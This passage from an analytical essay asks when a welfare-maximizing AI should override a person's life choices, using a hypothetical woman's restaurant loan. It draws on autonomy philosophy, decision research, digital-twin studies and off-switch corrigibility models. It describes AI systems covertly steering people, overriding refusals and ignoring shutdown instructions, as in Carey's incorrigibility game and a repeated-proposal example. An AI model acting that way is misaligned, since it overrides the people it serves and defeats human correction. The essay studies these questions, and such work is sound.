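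Handing over a decision is very different from having someone take it. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't choose each cut, but she chose to have the operation, and she can change her mind until the anesthetic takes effect. Maya could similarly ask the AI to manage her money, or even to pick her next career, and cancel the arrangement if she didn't like the results. She would be exercising her autonomy by doing so, but she exercises none if the AI blocks her loan because she *would have been* wise to let it decide. So even if Valdman is right, his argument supports an AI that offers to manage people's lives, and doesn't by itself support one that does so uninvited. His argument does weaken one defense of Maya, though. If she loses nothing when she freely lets someone else decide, then her welfare must depend on controlling who makes each decision rather than on making each one personally.

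Knutzen discusses Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who gladly adopts all her husband's preferences and forms few of her own. Some philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin, think she can be autonomous because she chooses to defer. Others think her servility makes her less autonomous even though she chose it. An AI that held this second view, and counted autonomy as part of welfare, would have a reason to interfere in her marriage. It would also have a reason to turn away people who were too eager to obey it.

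It can also be hard to tell whether a person has really handed anything over. A persuasive AI could get Maya to sign almost any agreement. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) raises the less sinister worry that people who treat an AI's advice as neutral may unknowingly adopt values its developers built in. It also acknowledges that delegating to AI can improve bad decisions and show people options they would never have considered. Maya could easily gain these benefits and absorb the developers' values in the same conversation.

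A dispute about the collective version of this question began in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should let the cars drive once they are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly defended human control. Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

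That distinction fits fairly well with the difference between delegating and losing control, since the passenger still picks the destination. According to Mills, Amodei has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. This makes sense only if self-direction matters for a reason other than the quality of the decisions, but that reason could be a right to self-government rather than a benefit to anyone's welfare.

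### What a theory of welfare leaves out

Darwall calls these two ways of valuing autonomy "autonomy as benefit" and "autonomy as demand". In his example, a middle-aged woman is visiting her parents, who want her to eat her broccoli. When she was three, they could treat her protests only as information about her welfare, meaning how unpleasant she would find eating it and whether forcing her would do harm later. Suppose they now make the same calculation, give proper weight to how much an adult benefits from making her own choices, and still conclude that she would be better off if they nagged her into eating it.

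Darwall thinks the parents would almost certainly be wrong, but his main objection is that in reasoning this way at all they would already have had "one or two thoughts too many". Their daughter has the authority to demand that they leave her dinner alone, and they would have failed to respect it.

No theory of welfare captures this. However large A is, the AI will still weigh Maya's refusal against other things when it decides what to do with her. The parents in Darwall's example are bad at the calculation, so in practice the two ways of valuing autonomy would usually lead them to the same decision. An AI that calculates well would reach different decisions much more often, depending on which way it valued autonomy.

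A welfare maximizer can set Darwall's objection aside, as it would any argument from rights, because he doesn't argue that respecting people's demands makes their lives go better. His distinction is more damaging to some arguments for a large A. Darwall suspects that many people like preference-based theories because they feel that everyone should get something like a vote on their own affairs, not because they think getting what they want is always good for them. He mentions environmentalists who work for results that will come long after they die, and who can hardly benefit in proportion to how much they care.

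The same could be true of the example in which the AI secretly ran Maya's successful restaurant. People who find it disturbing may be noticing that the AI wronged her and concluding from this that her life went worse. If so, they have a good objection to what the AI did, but it gives a welfare maximizer no reason to act differently.

### How much weight would protect Maya?

Suppose anyway that autonomy is part of welfare. The AI still has to compare it with everything else. With the more capable AI's values for C and S, and 0.15 for the happiness Maya loses when it overrides her, the constitutive part of A would have to be at least this large to protect her:

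| What the AI would do | G | Happiness lost | C + S | Constitutive loss must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly block the loan | 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Steer her away from the smaller loan, undetected | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Steer her away from the full loan, undetected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steer her away from a much worse mistake, undetected | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

On the scale assumed earlier, a constitutive loss of 0.30 is about as bad as being one standard deviation less happy for three and a half months. It seems believable that losing control of a major career decision is that bad, so an objective-list theorist can plausibly protect Maya from the open override. A loss of 1 is harder to believe but not crazy. To protect her in the last row, the theorist would have to think that a single act of steering that she never notices is as bad for her as three years of being much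 less happy. Few people would say that, and whatever weight they give self-direction, preventing a bad enough mistake would outweigh it.

Giving self-direction more weight also gives a welfare maximizer more reason to override some people's choices when doing so would increase self-direction overall. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which is all a welfare maximizer can do, from honoring it. Someone who honors honesty doesn't lie, while someone who promotes it tries to bring about as much honesty as possible and will tell a lie if that prevents two other people from lying.

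Darwall imagines a case where the shock of seeing you interfere with one person would stop somebody else from interfering with another person in exactly the same way. If autonomy is just a good thing to have more of, you have no reason on balance to leave the first person alone, because there will be one interference either way. If your interference would prevent two others, you should go ahead. So if Maya were going to bully her two brothers into quitting their jobs to wait tables for her, the AI could override her to protect autonomy. Giving autonomy more weight wouldn't help her, since her brothers' autonomy would get the same extra weight.

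The AI may have a reason to override Maya even without considering the brothers. If the restaurant fails, she could spend ten years paying off debts, with far fewer choices than she has now. Suppose an override would reduce her autonomy by 0.3 units, and failure, which has an 80 percent chance, would reduce it by 0.5. The expected loss from failure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so an AI that maximized only her autonomy might block the loan.

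Some people would give autonomy absolute priority instead of a weight. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that no reward can make up for losing it. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and becomes the guardian of the whole species because it decides everything better than people can. Krook's main support is the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South said that the people they enslaved were happy, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass's reply is a strong answer to the slave owners, but it doesn't support absolute priority, because if enslaved people were miserable, a hedonist can condemn slavery too. Krook needs a case in which people without autonomy really are happy, but tends to deny that there are any.

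Absolute priority is also hard to combine with maximizing. An AI that gave autonomy absolute priority and promoted it would put the smallest increase in anyone's autonomy ahead of curing every migraine in the world, and would still override Maya for the sake of her brothers. It also could not use a continuous welfare function like Perrier's, in which small enough changes in the inputs make only small changes in welfare. If a gain in ordinary goods raises Maya's welfare by some fixed amount, a small enough loss of autonomy will lower it by less, so an AI maximizing that function will accept the trade.

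An AI that *honored* autonomy absolutely would leave Maya alone in every row of the table, and would leave her brothers to deal with her themselves. But it would no longer be a welfare maximizer, because it would follow a constraint on its own conduct even when breaking it would produce more welfare.

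## Who judges better what is good for a person?

G is 1 in the ledger because the AI thinks Maya's restaurant has an 80 percent chance of failing, and we accepted that forecast in the arguments about happiness and self-direction. Mill gives a reason to distrust such forecasts in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, where he writes that the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". If the same is true of the AI, G will usually be small or negative, and the AI will have a reason to leave people alone even if it sees no value in freedom.

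Mill thinks a person is the best judge of her own good because she has by far the strongest interest in it and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Even true ones are as likely as not to be misapplied to a particular person. One such presumption might be that 80 percent of new restaurants fail.

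Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, distinguishes Mill's argument about competence from his argument about individuality, which says that people develop by making their own choices. Turner thinks only the argument about competence could support a rule as strict as the harm principle. The argument about individuality justifies only a presumption against interference, because a utilitarian has to weigh personal development against other goods. But if an adult is always the most competent judge of her own good, replacing her decision with someone else's is always irrational. Mill reasoned the same way about towns and countries, arguing that outsiders know too little about their internal affairs to run them.

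Turner reads Mill as wanting to give each decision to whoever was most competent to make it, which is also why Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. If the AI becomes a better judge of Maya's good than she is, the same principle favors letting the AI decide for her. In an 1832 article that Turner quotes, Mill conceded that "there may be a wiser government in the moon, perhaps", and asked how anyone was supposed to get at it. A very capable AI would be roughly such a government, but one that people could reach. Turner believes Mill could give up the strict version of the competence argument in light of modern psychology and keep the argument about individuality.

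Judging well what is good for a person takes the right motive, information about the relevant facts, and skill in reasoning from them. A benevolent AI removes the problem of motive. Mill was worried about people like the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theater because they disapproved of them. He complained that the public often ignores the pleasure of the people it censures and consults only its own preferences. A welfare maximizer has no such distaste for what people enjoy. It may even care more steadily about Maya's old age than Maya does, since she is signing the lease now and her older self will have to live on her savings at sixty. Mill's argument against such an AI therefore depends on information and skill.

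### How well do people choose?

Researchers can't randomly order people to quit their jobs or leave their spouses. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, instead invited people who were struggling with a decision to decide by coin toss. His website recorded 22,511 usable tosses, on questions that ranged from growing a beard to having a child. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

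Many people ignored the coin, but on important decisions, heads (which told people to make a change) raised the share who had made one by 11.2 percentage points after six months. The heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting decisions, the people whose decisions it changed must account for that whole difference, so the change made them about 0.24 / 0.112 = 2.15 points happier on average.

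| Decision | Effect of making the change on happiness after six months | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All decisions | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.90 |
| Important decisions | 2.15 | 0.88 to 3.43 |
| Less important decisions | −0.08 | −0.46 to 0.30 |
| Quitting a job | 5.20 | 0.67 to 9.74 |
| Ending a relationship | 2.70 | 0.23 to 5.17 |
| Starting a business | 5.26 | −5.93 to 16.44 |

The ranges follow from Levitt's estimates and standard errors. An earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016), described the effect for important decisions as about one standard deviation. An effect of that size, if it lasted a year, would be roughly as large as the gain the AI expects from stopping Maya.

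These results are a problem for Mill. A stranger who told everyone facing an important decision "if you can't decide, make the change" would apparently have given good advice, using a general presumption and knowing nothing about anyone's feelings. But the presumption works only for people who are torn, and they have to tell the stranger that they are. The presumption also favors Maya's plan. If people tend to stay too long in jobs they are thinking of leaving, an AI that keeps her in hers adds to that mistake.

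The evidence is weaker than the number of tosses suggests. Levitt recruited mainly through his *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and his participants tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also unusual in being willing to let a coin decide questions such as whether to divorce. Participants returned only 8,159 surveys at six months, and those who had obeyed the coin may have been more likely to respond. Two months after the toss, Levitt found no clear effect on the main happiness measure, even for important decisions. The estimate for starting a business, the decision most like Maya's, is too imprecise to be informative because its range is wider than the happiness scale.

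Maya has also made up her mind, whereas Levitt's method measures the effect on people so undecided that a coin could sway them, about one in nine of those facing important decisions. It can't show whether people who are confident about a plan are right to be. Six months is also too short to judge a restaurant that may run out of money in its third year.

### Predictable mistakes

The philosopher Sarah Conly and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both argue against Mill by citing evidence that people make predictable mistakes. People give too much weight to the present, for example, and underestimate their own risks. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly concludes that the state should sometimes forbid choices that defeat people's own goals. She argues that banning cigarettes would give most smokers more of what they want, since they want to live long and healthy lives. Sunstein's *Why Nudge?*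 (2014) mostly recommends gentler methods, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Both are mainly weak paternalists, since they don't try to change people's goals.

Researchers can easily reproduce some of these mistakes. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed classic experiments with about 2,000 Americans. Changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations, and showing people a number before they made an estimate (an anchor) shifted their estimates by 0.93. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used a betting task from the same data, in which only 30 percent of people chose the strategy that would win most often.

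Giving people the facts may not be enough to fix such mistakes. Levitt's website showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about their decision. Some people considering quitting a job read that job openings had risen by nearly 70 percent since 2009, while others read that the unemployed were happier than people who disliked their jobs. The choice of fact had no detectable effect on what visitors did. A conversation with a good adviser offers much more than one statistic on a web page, but Maya might well hear the failure rate for restaurants and still sign the lease.

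The usual reply to Conly and Sunstein is that human planners have the same biases as everyone else and suffer less from their mistakes than the people they plan for. This is a good objection to giving a ministry more power, but it is weaker against an AI, which need not share human biases and can check its forecasts against millions of past cases.

A more useful reply for Maya is that the biases lead to opposite mistakes. If people are too optimistic, too many of them open restaurants, but if they are too attached to the life they have, as Levitt's results suggest, too few do. Knowing that people err isn't enough for the AI to tell which mistake Maya is making. It needs to know about her in particular, and it will do harm if it corrects the wrong mistake.

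### What an AI can know about one person

The best available test of such knowledge is the digital twin, a language model that researchers give information about a real person and ask to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, in which each person and their twin answered the same questions.

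Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. A model that knew only demographic facts such as age, sex and income scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the twins' score.

The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own answers was also low, at about 0.20. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

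Other researchers have reported much higher correlations for digital twins, but they often calculate them across questions instead of across people. The difference matters a lot here. Suppose Maya and one of her brothers answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model gives the same typical answers for both of them:

| | How much do friends matter to you? | How much do you like taking risks? | How much do you enjoy traffic jams? |
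| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Her brother | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Model, for either of them | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Across the three questions, the model's answers correlate at about 0.9 with both Maya's and her brother's. The correlations are high because nearly everyone values friends and hates traffic. But the model's answers don't show whether Maya or her brother is the risk-taker. To find that out, one has to compare different people's answers to a single question, as Peng and colleagues did. To judge whether Maya in particular should open a restaurant, an AI needs to know how she differs from other people.

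Work from 2026 shows the same gap. Zhang and Ma tested newer models on a set of reasoning and decision tasks and found correlations that were mostly below 0.30 across people but much higher across questions. Wang and colleagues reanalyzed 12 experiments and found that, once they removed the average effect of each experimental condition, the twins had a median correlation of only 0.028 with the people they represented. In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average human effect fairly well but gave almost no information about who had responded more than others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual, because many models give answers close to those they would predict for people in general.

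Better models have not reliably solved this so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. Wang and colleagues included GPT-5.4 in a further test and found that newer models improved some results but did not reliably reduce the need to ask real people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. It adds that the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant made models behave less like people.

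Predictions could improve on 0.2, because stronger models now exist and these twins were based mostly on questionnaires. Zhang and Ma found that the relevance of the information mattered a great deal. When they predicted personality, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as everything they had. An AI that had read Maya's messages for ten years and knew how she slept before a big catering job would have far more relevant evidence. People's inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be, but the limit is fairly high. Wang and colleagues report that earlier twins matched people's answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, about 88 percent of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers. This means people matched their own answers about 82 percent of the time. Mill's claim about information is therefore still fairly strong against the systems that researchers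 have tested, but probably weak against a much more capable AI that watches people closely.

Until then, the kinds of mistakes these models make matter. Peng and colleagues found that twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so the models treated people as more alike than they are. An AI with this fault would underestimate how much an unusual person could love running a kitchen. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, whose choices a paternalist may be especially tempted to correct.

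The twins were also too rational. In Zhang and Ma's vaccine scenario, between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of them refused the vaccine, depending on the model, compared with about 45 percent of people in earlier research. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins minded algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising less than the people they represented. An AI that relied on such twins would underestimate how much Maya minds being managed by an AI, and so would set A and C too low.

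Knowing individuals better can lead an AI to interfere more or less. With A at 0.15 and the more capable AI's values for C and S, it interferes when G is above 0.7. Suppose 100 people want to open restaurants. G is 1.6 for the 50 who are unsuited to the work and −0.4 for the 50 who are well suited to it. The average is 0.6, so an AI that can't tell them apart leaves everyone alone, while one that can stops 50 people. If G is instead 2 for the unsuited half, the average is 0.8, and the less-informed AI stops all 100 while the better-informed AI still stops only 50. Mill was right that outsiders misapply general presumptions, but an AI that relies on them interferes less only when they favor leaving people alone.

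### Following advice is not evidence that it was good

If people followed an AI's advice and did well, that would be some evidence that it knew what was good for them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. One group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed their hobbies.

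Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time, and Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that they became more careful as the stakes rose.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem with the model felt slightly worse than people who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference in well-being between the two groups. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. It also improved their well-being a little compared with impersonal advice, but not above that of the hobby group.

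The advice may still have been useful. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't measure how people would have done without one, and hardly anyone can tell within three weeks whether a career change was wise. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may well advise people better. But people were willing to act on GPT-4o's advice without good evidence that it would improve their lives. If Maya gives up her restaurant after a talk with the AI, her agreement is weak evidence that the AI was right and mostly shows that she was easy to steer.

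### What Maya will choose, how she will feel, and what is good for her

The twin studies mainly measure how well a model predicts people's answers and choices. Better data can improve such predictions, and anyone can check them against what people later do. Maya has no great advantage in predicting her own choices, and an AI could easily forecast better than Levitt's participants did. Among those who said they would certainly make a change, only about 80 percent had made it two months after a coin toss in favor of it, and fewer than half after a toss against it.

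But predicting her choice is different from estimating G. Knowing that Maya will sign the lease on Tuesday, or that a story about a bankrupt chef would stop her, helps the AI steer her but not decide whether it should. An AI could become extremely good at changing people's decisions while still having a fairly crude idea of what is good for them.

To estimate G, the AI has to predict what will happen to the restaurant and how Maya will feel about it. A person can know her own feelings best without knowing her own circumstances best, although Mill claimed that she knows both best. An AI with good records probably knows more than Maya about rents, competitors and the local demand for noodles. If it found that her chance of failure was 60 percent rather than 80, G would be 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, and the AI would let her go ahead.

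Maya's feelings are harder to predict, because she will live only one of the two lives and nobody will observe how happy she would have been in the other. Experiments like Levitt's compare groups, so the AI has to guess how far she differs from the average. She has evidence about this that the AI may lack, such as how she felt on the night she cooked for sixty people and everything went wrong, though she may misread it. Better data about Maya and other people can reduce the uncertainty, at least if her later reports of happiness are a fair measure of how she feels.

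Data can't settle what is good for Maya without a theory of welfare. On a hedonist theory, a perfect forecast of her feelings would settle nearly everything. On a desire theory, the AI also needs to know what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. It can study how people change their minds when they learn more, but data can't determine which informed version of Maya should have her preferences counted, the one who has read every bankruptcy report or the one who has run a kitchen for a year. On an objective-list theory, someone has to decide how to weigh achievement against security, because records of other people's restaurants don't determine the weights.

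These differences can change what the AI does. Suppose its original forecast of Maya's happiness is exactly right. If only happiness counts, G is 1 and the AI stops her. But suppose that trying to build something of her own also adds 0.6 units to her welfare, whether or not the restaurant survives. Failure then lowers her welfare by 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, and success raises it by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. G is now 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.4, and the AI leaves her alone.

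The AI could know every fact about Maya and still be wrong about the 0.6 figure. Maya could be wrong about it too, unless her own values determine the correct figure. On a desire theory they largely do, so when she refuses the AI's help, it may learn something about her welfare that it could not have worked out from the outcomes alone.

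## When should uncertainty make an AI take no for an answer?

Maya's refusal can protect her if the AI learns something new about her welfare from it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an AI should accept a refusal. Their model is of a robot with an off switch, but it applies to any plan that a person can veto. The AI has a plan that would change a person's welfare by an amount U, and it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can impose the plan, drop it, or propose it and accept the person's answer. In Maya's case, the plan is to block her loan, and U is how much that would change her welfare.

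To see what her answer is worth by itself, set A, C and S to zero. The AI then has no reason to hold back except that Maya may know better. Suppose that she always judges rightly:

1. If U is positive, she accepts the plan and gains U. If U is negative, she refuses and gains nothing. Either way she gets max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero.
2. max(U, 0) is never less than U. So its average, M = E[max(U, 0)], is at least E[U], which is what the AI expects from imposing the plan.
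3. max(U, 0) is never less than zero either, so M is at least what the AI gets by dropping the plan.
4. Deferring is therefore at least as good as the better of the other two options: M ≥ max(E[U], 0).

M exceeds E[U] by the average harm that her refusals prevent, so asking is strictly better than imposing if there is any chance that the plan would hurt her. The AI could be 99 percent sure of its plan and still do best by asking. But asking has this advantage only because her answer depends on U. If she answered by tossing a coin, the AI would do better to act on its own forecast.

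### How much error can deference survive?

Suppose the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and mean 1, the value of G used so far. For a bell curve with mean μ, M = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z and φ(z) is its height at z. With σ = 2, M is about 1.40, so the AI gains about 0.40 units by asking. With σ = 0.5, M is about 1.004, so the AI gains only about 0.004 units, which on the scale assumed earlier is about as good as being one standard deviation happier for a day and a half.

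*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a person who sometimes picks the worse option. Suppose Maya does so with a fixed probability e. When she errs, she accepts a harmful plan or refuses a helpful one, so she gets min(U, 0), the smaller of U and zero. Since max(U, 0) and min(U, 0) add to U, the average of min(U, 0) is E[U] − M, or 1 − M here. Deferring is then worth (1 − e)M + e(1 − M). Imposing is worth 1, so deferring is better only if e is below (M − 1)/(2M − 1).

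| | Unsure AI (σ = 2) | Confident AI (σ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that stopping Maya would hurt her | 31% | 2.3% |
| Value of deferring if she never errs | 1.40 | 1.004 |
| Value of deferring if she errs 10% of the time | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Expected gain from stopping her after she says no, if she errs 10% of the time | −0.62 | 0.82 |
| Deferring beats imposing if she errs less than | 22% | 0.4% |

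Maya knows just as much about herself and makes just as many mistakes in both columns, but the unsure AI accepts her refusal and the confident one overrides it. Hardly anyone gets major life decisions right 99.6 percent of the time, and the evidence on predictable mistakes suggests that most people fall far short of that. As the AI learns more, ordinary human error becomes enough reason for it to ignore what people say.

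Learning usually changes the AI's mean estimate as well. If the AI discovers that stopping Maya would hurt her, it will leave her alone without being told to. A better-informed AI may well leave her alone more often, but its decision will depend less and less on her answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion for some people. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it ought to do and the toddler doesn't. Designers could try to fix the problem by making an AI less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an AI asks more often and achieves less for the person it serves. A welfare maximizer would therefore have a reason to remove the artificial doubt.

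A fixed error rate may be unfair to Maya, since people are less likely to choose wrongly when one option is far better than the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of error has this feature, as does the model in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), where random noise blurs the person's view of how much better one option is. If we apply that paper's formula to Maya, deferring beats imposing as long as the noise has a standard deviation below about 3.3 units for the unsure AI and about 0.23 for the confident one. These limits are on noise rather than error rates, but confidence still makes the AI far less tolerant of error.

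The other losses from interference also favor accepting Maya's refusal. The G in the ledger should be the AI's estimate after it has heard her refusal, and an override is justified only if G exceeds A + C + S, which was 0.7 for an open override by the more capable AI. With those losses included, the unsure AI accepts her no if she errs less than about 40 percent of the time, and the confident AI if she errs less than about 6 percent of the time. The 6 percent limit is much more forgiving than 0.4 percent, but most of the difference comes from S, the loss of trust among other people, which doesn't depend on what Maya knows.

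### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows why a curious AI won't necessarily defer to humans, even though asking them is a way to learn. In one example, an AI assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2 percent of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking.

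The assistant still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer. It can listen, conclude that a no is probably a mistake, and book the room anyway. Deferring also requires giving up the option of acting after a refusal. A long, attentive conversation with Maya could lower the confident AI's estimate from 1 to 0.82, and she could still find afterward that her loan was gone.

An AI can also have good reasons to override a person who makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being switched off when it has information the person lacks. Maya, for example, may reason flawlessly but not know that a large chain has just rented the building next door. The AI could tell her, and communicating never lowers the total the two can expect to achieve, but if they can exchange only a limited amount of information,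 it sometimes makes the AI defer less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies the situation that seems closest to Maya's, in which only the person knows what she wants, only the AI knows how good its proposal is, and each has to decide how far to trust the other.

So e depends partly on how the AI asks, not only on Maya. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) deals with AI assistance that takes account of what a person with limited time and attention can evaluate. To get useful answers, the AI could show Maya three years of accounts from similar restaurants and give her a week to think. If it steered her to a yes, it would learn nothing about U from her answer.

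A refusal is also less final when the AI can make another proposal. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about this family of models, describes a game with a hundred rounds. If the person rejects one action and tells the AI to shut off, the AI does better to stay on and suggest a different action, because that one might have positive value. When Maya refuses to let such an AI cancel the loan, it proposes a smaller loan, then a food truck, then a business partner. An AI that keeps trying after a no isn't deferring, even if its suggestions are good. However, the post also notes that an AI that fails in this way tends to wait or look for more information, and is unlikely to go ahead with the action the person refused.

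### When the AI has the wrong model of the person

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the problem to many decisions. In each round, a person orders a robot to take an action, sometimes a poor one. The robot uses her orders to estimate what she cares about, then takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if she ordered a different one. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person isn't perfectly rational, the best robot of this kind, by sometimes disobeying, gets her more of what she cares about on average than a robot that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best anyway. Disobedience eventually helped most with the people who gave the worst orders, although the robot took longer to learn what they cared about.

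This result assumes the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also gave the robot the wrong list of things she might care about. When the list also included irrelevant items, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. When the list left out things she cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and she was sometimes worse off than if it had simply followed orders.

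The second mistake is the dangerous one for Maya. Suppose the AI's model of her covers money, health and stress but omits the satisfaction of building something of her own. Whenever she gives up some security for that satisfaction, the AI records an error. If it finds 3 such choices among her last 20 decisions, it estimates e at 15 percent, far above the 0.4 percent that the confident AI will tolerate when A, C and S are zero. She may have made no mistakes, but the AI has counted evidence that its model is wrong as evidence that her judgment is poor.

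Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for the first ten rounds while testing whether its model could account for the person's orders. If the model often can't, the robot assumes that it has left something out and keeps obeying. In their simulations, this recovered much of what the robot had lost through missing items and did almost no harm when the list was complete. The test relies on a simple method of estimation that nearly always treats a person's first order as correct. The theoretically optimal robot doesn't always do this, so it can't be tested as easily. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

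A welfare maximizer could use this check to discover that Maya takes pride in building things. The check would do less to correct an AI that already knew about her pride and so predicted her choices well, but valued that pride only for the pleasure it brought her.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm such a fault can do. In one of his games, a programming error has a 10 percent chance of reversing a sign in the AI's account of what the person values. In half of those cases, or 5 percent of all games, the AI pursues an outcome that leaves her 50 units worse off. It ignores her instruction to shut down because, by its faulty account, the instruction is a mistake. She can gain at most 2 units in the other cases, which doesn't make up for the expected loss of 2.5, so no strategy makes the game worth playing. If the designers force the AI to shut down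 when told, she can secure an expected gain of 0.9 units. Even that protection fails if the AI can avoid the situation in which she would give the instruction.

Carey argues that people want a veto mostly in case something has gone wrong with the AI, but uncertainty provides one only if the AI's uncertainty was itself built correctly. To be safe, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Neth makes a similar complaint about the AI's starting beliefs. If people's answers are fallible, whether the AI accepts a refusal depends on those beliefs. They are presumably just as hard to get right as a written description of human values, which uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

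### When the person cannot rank her options

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a person first sends the AI a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The AI learns her tastes from these, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. If she is perfectly rational and the AI is uncertain, deferring is always best. If she is only boundedly rational, the AI's uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, an AI that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

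Even a small burden from being asked changes the result for a person with perfect judgment. An AI that is certain of her tastes never asks, because it expects no benefit from asking. For the confident AI, the whole benefit of asking an infallible Maya was 0.004 units, and she could easily lose more than that if answering its questions spoiled a weekend.

These models mostly assume that a person can rank her options. Maya may not be able to rank a secure job against a restaurant of her own, because the two are good in different ways. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that if an AI forces a person to choose between options she can't compare, she will look irrational to it. Maya might pick the restaurant on Monday and the job on Thursday. The AI sees her contradict herself, concludes that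 her answers are mostly noise, and gives her refusal less weight.

The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare them. An AI that understood this answer would stop treating her changes of mind as errors, but it might still not leave the decision to her. If neither option is better for Maya, blocking the loan is no worse for her than allowing it, and a small gain to anyone else could justify blocking it. Incomparability supports her veto only if choosing for herself has value of its own, or if the AI's interference has other bad effects.

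### Does the uncertainty ever run out?

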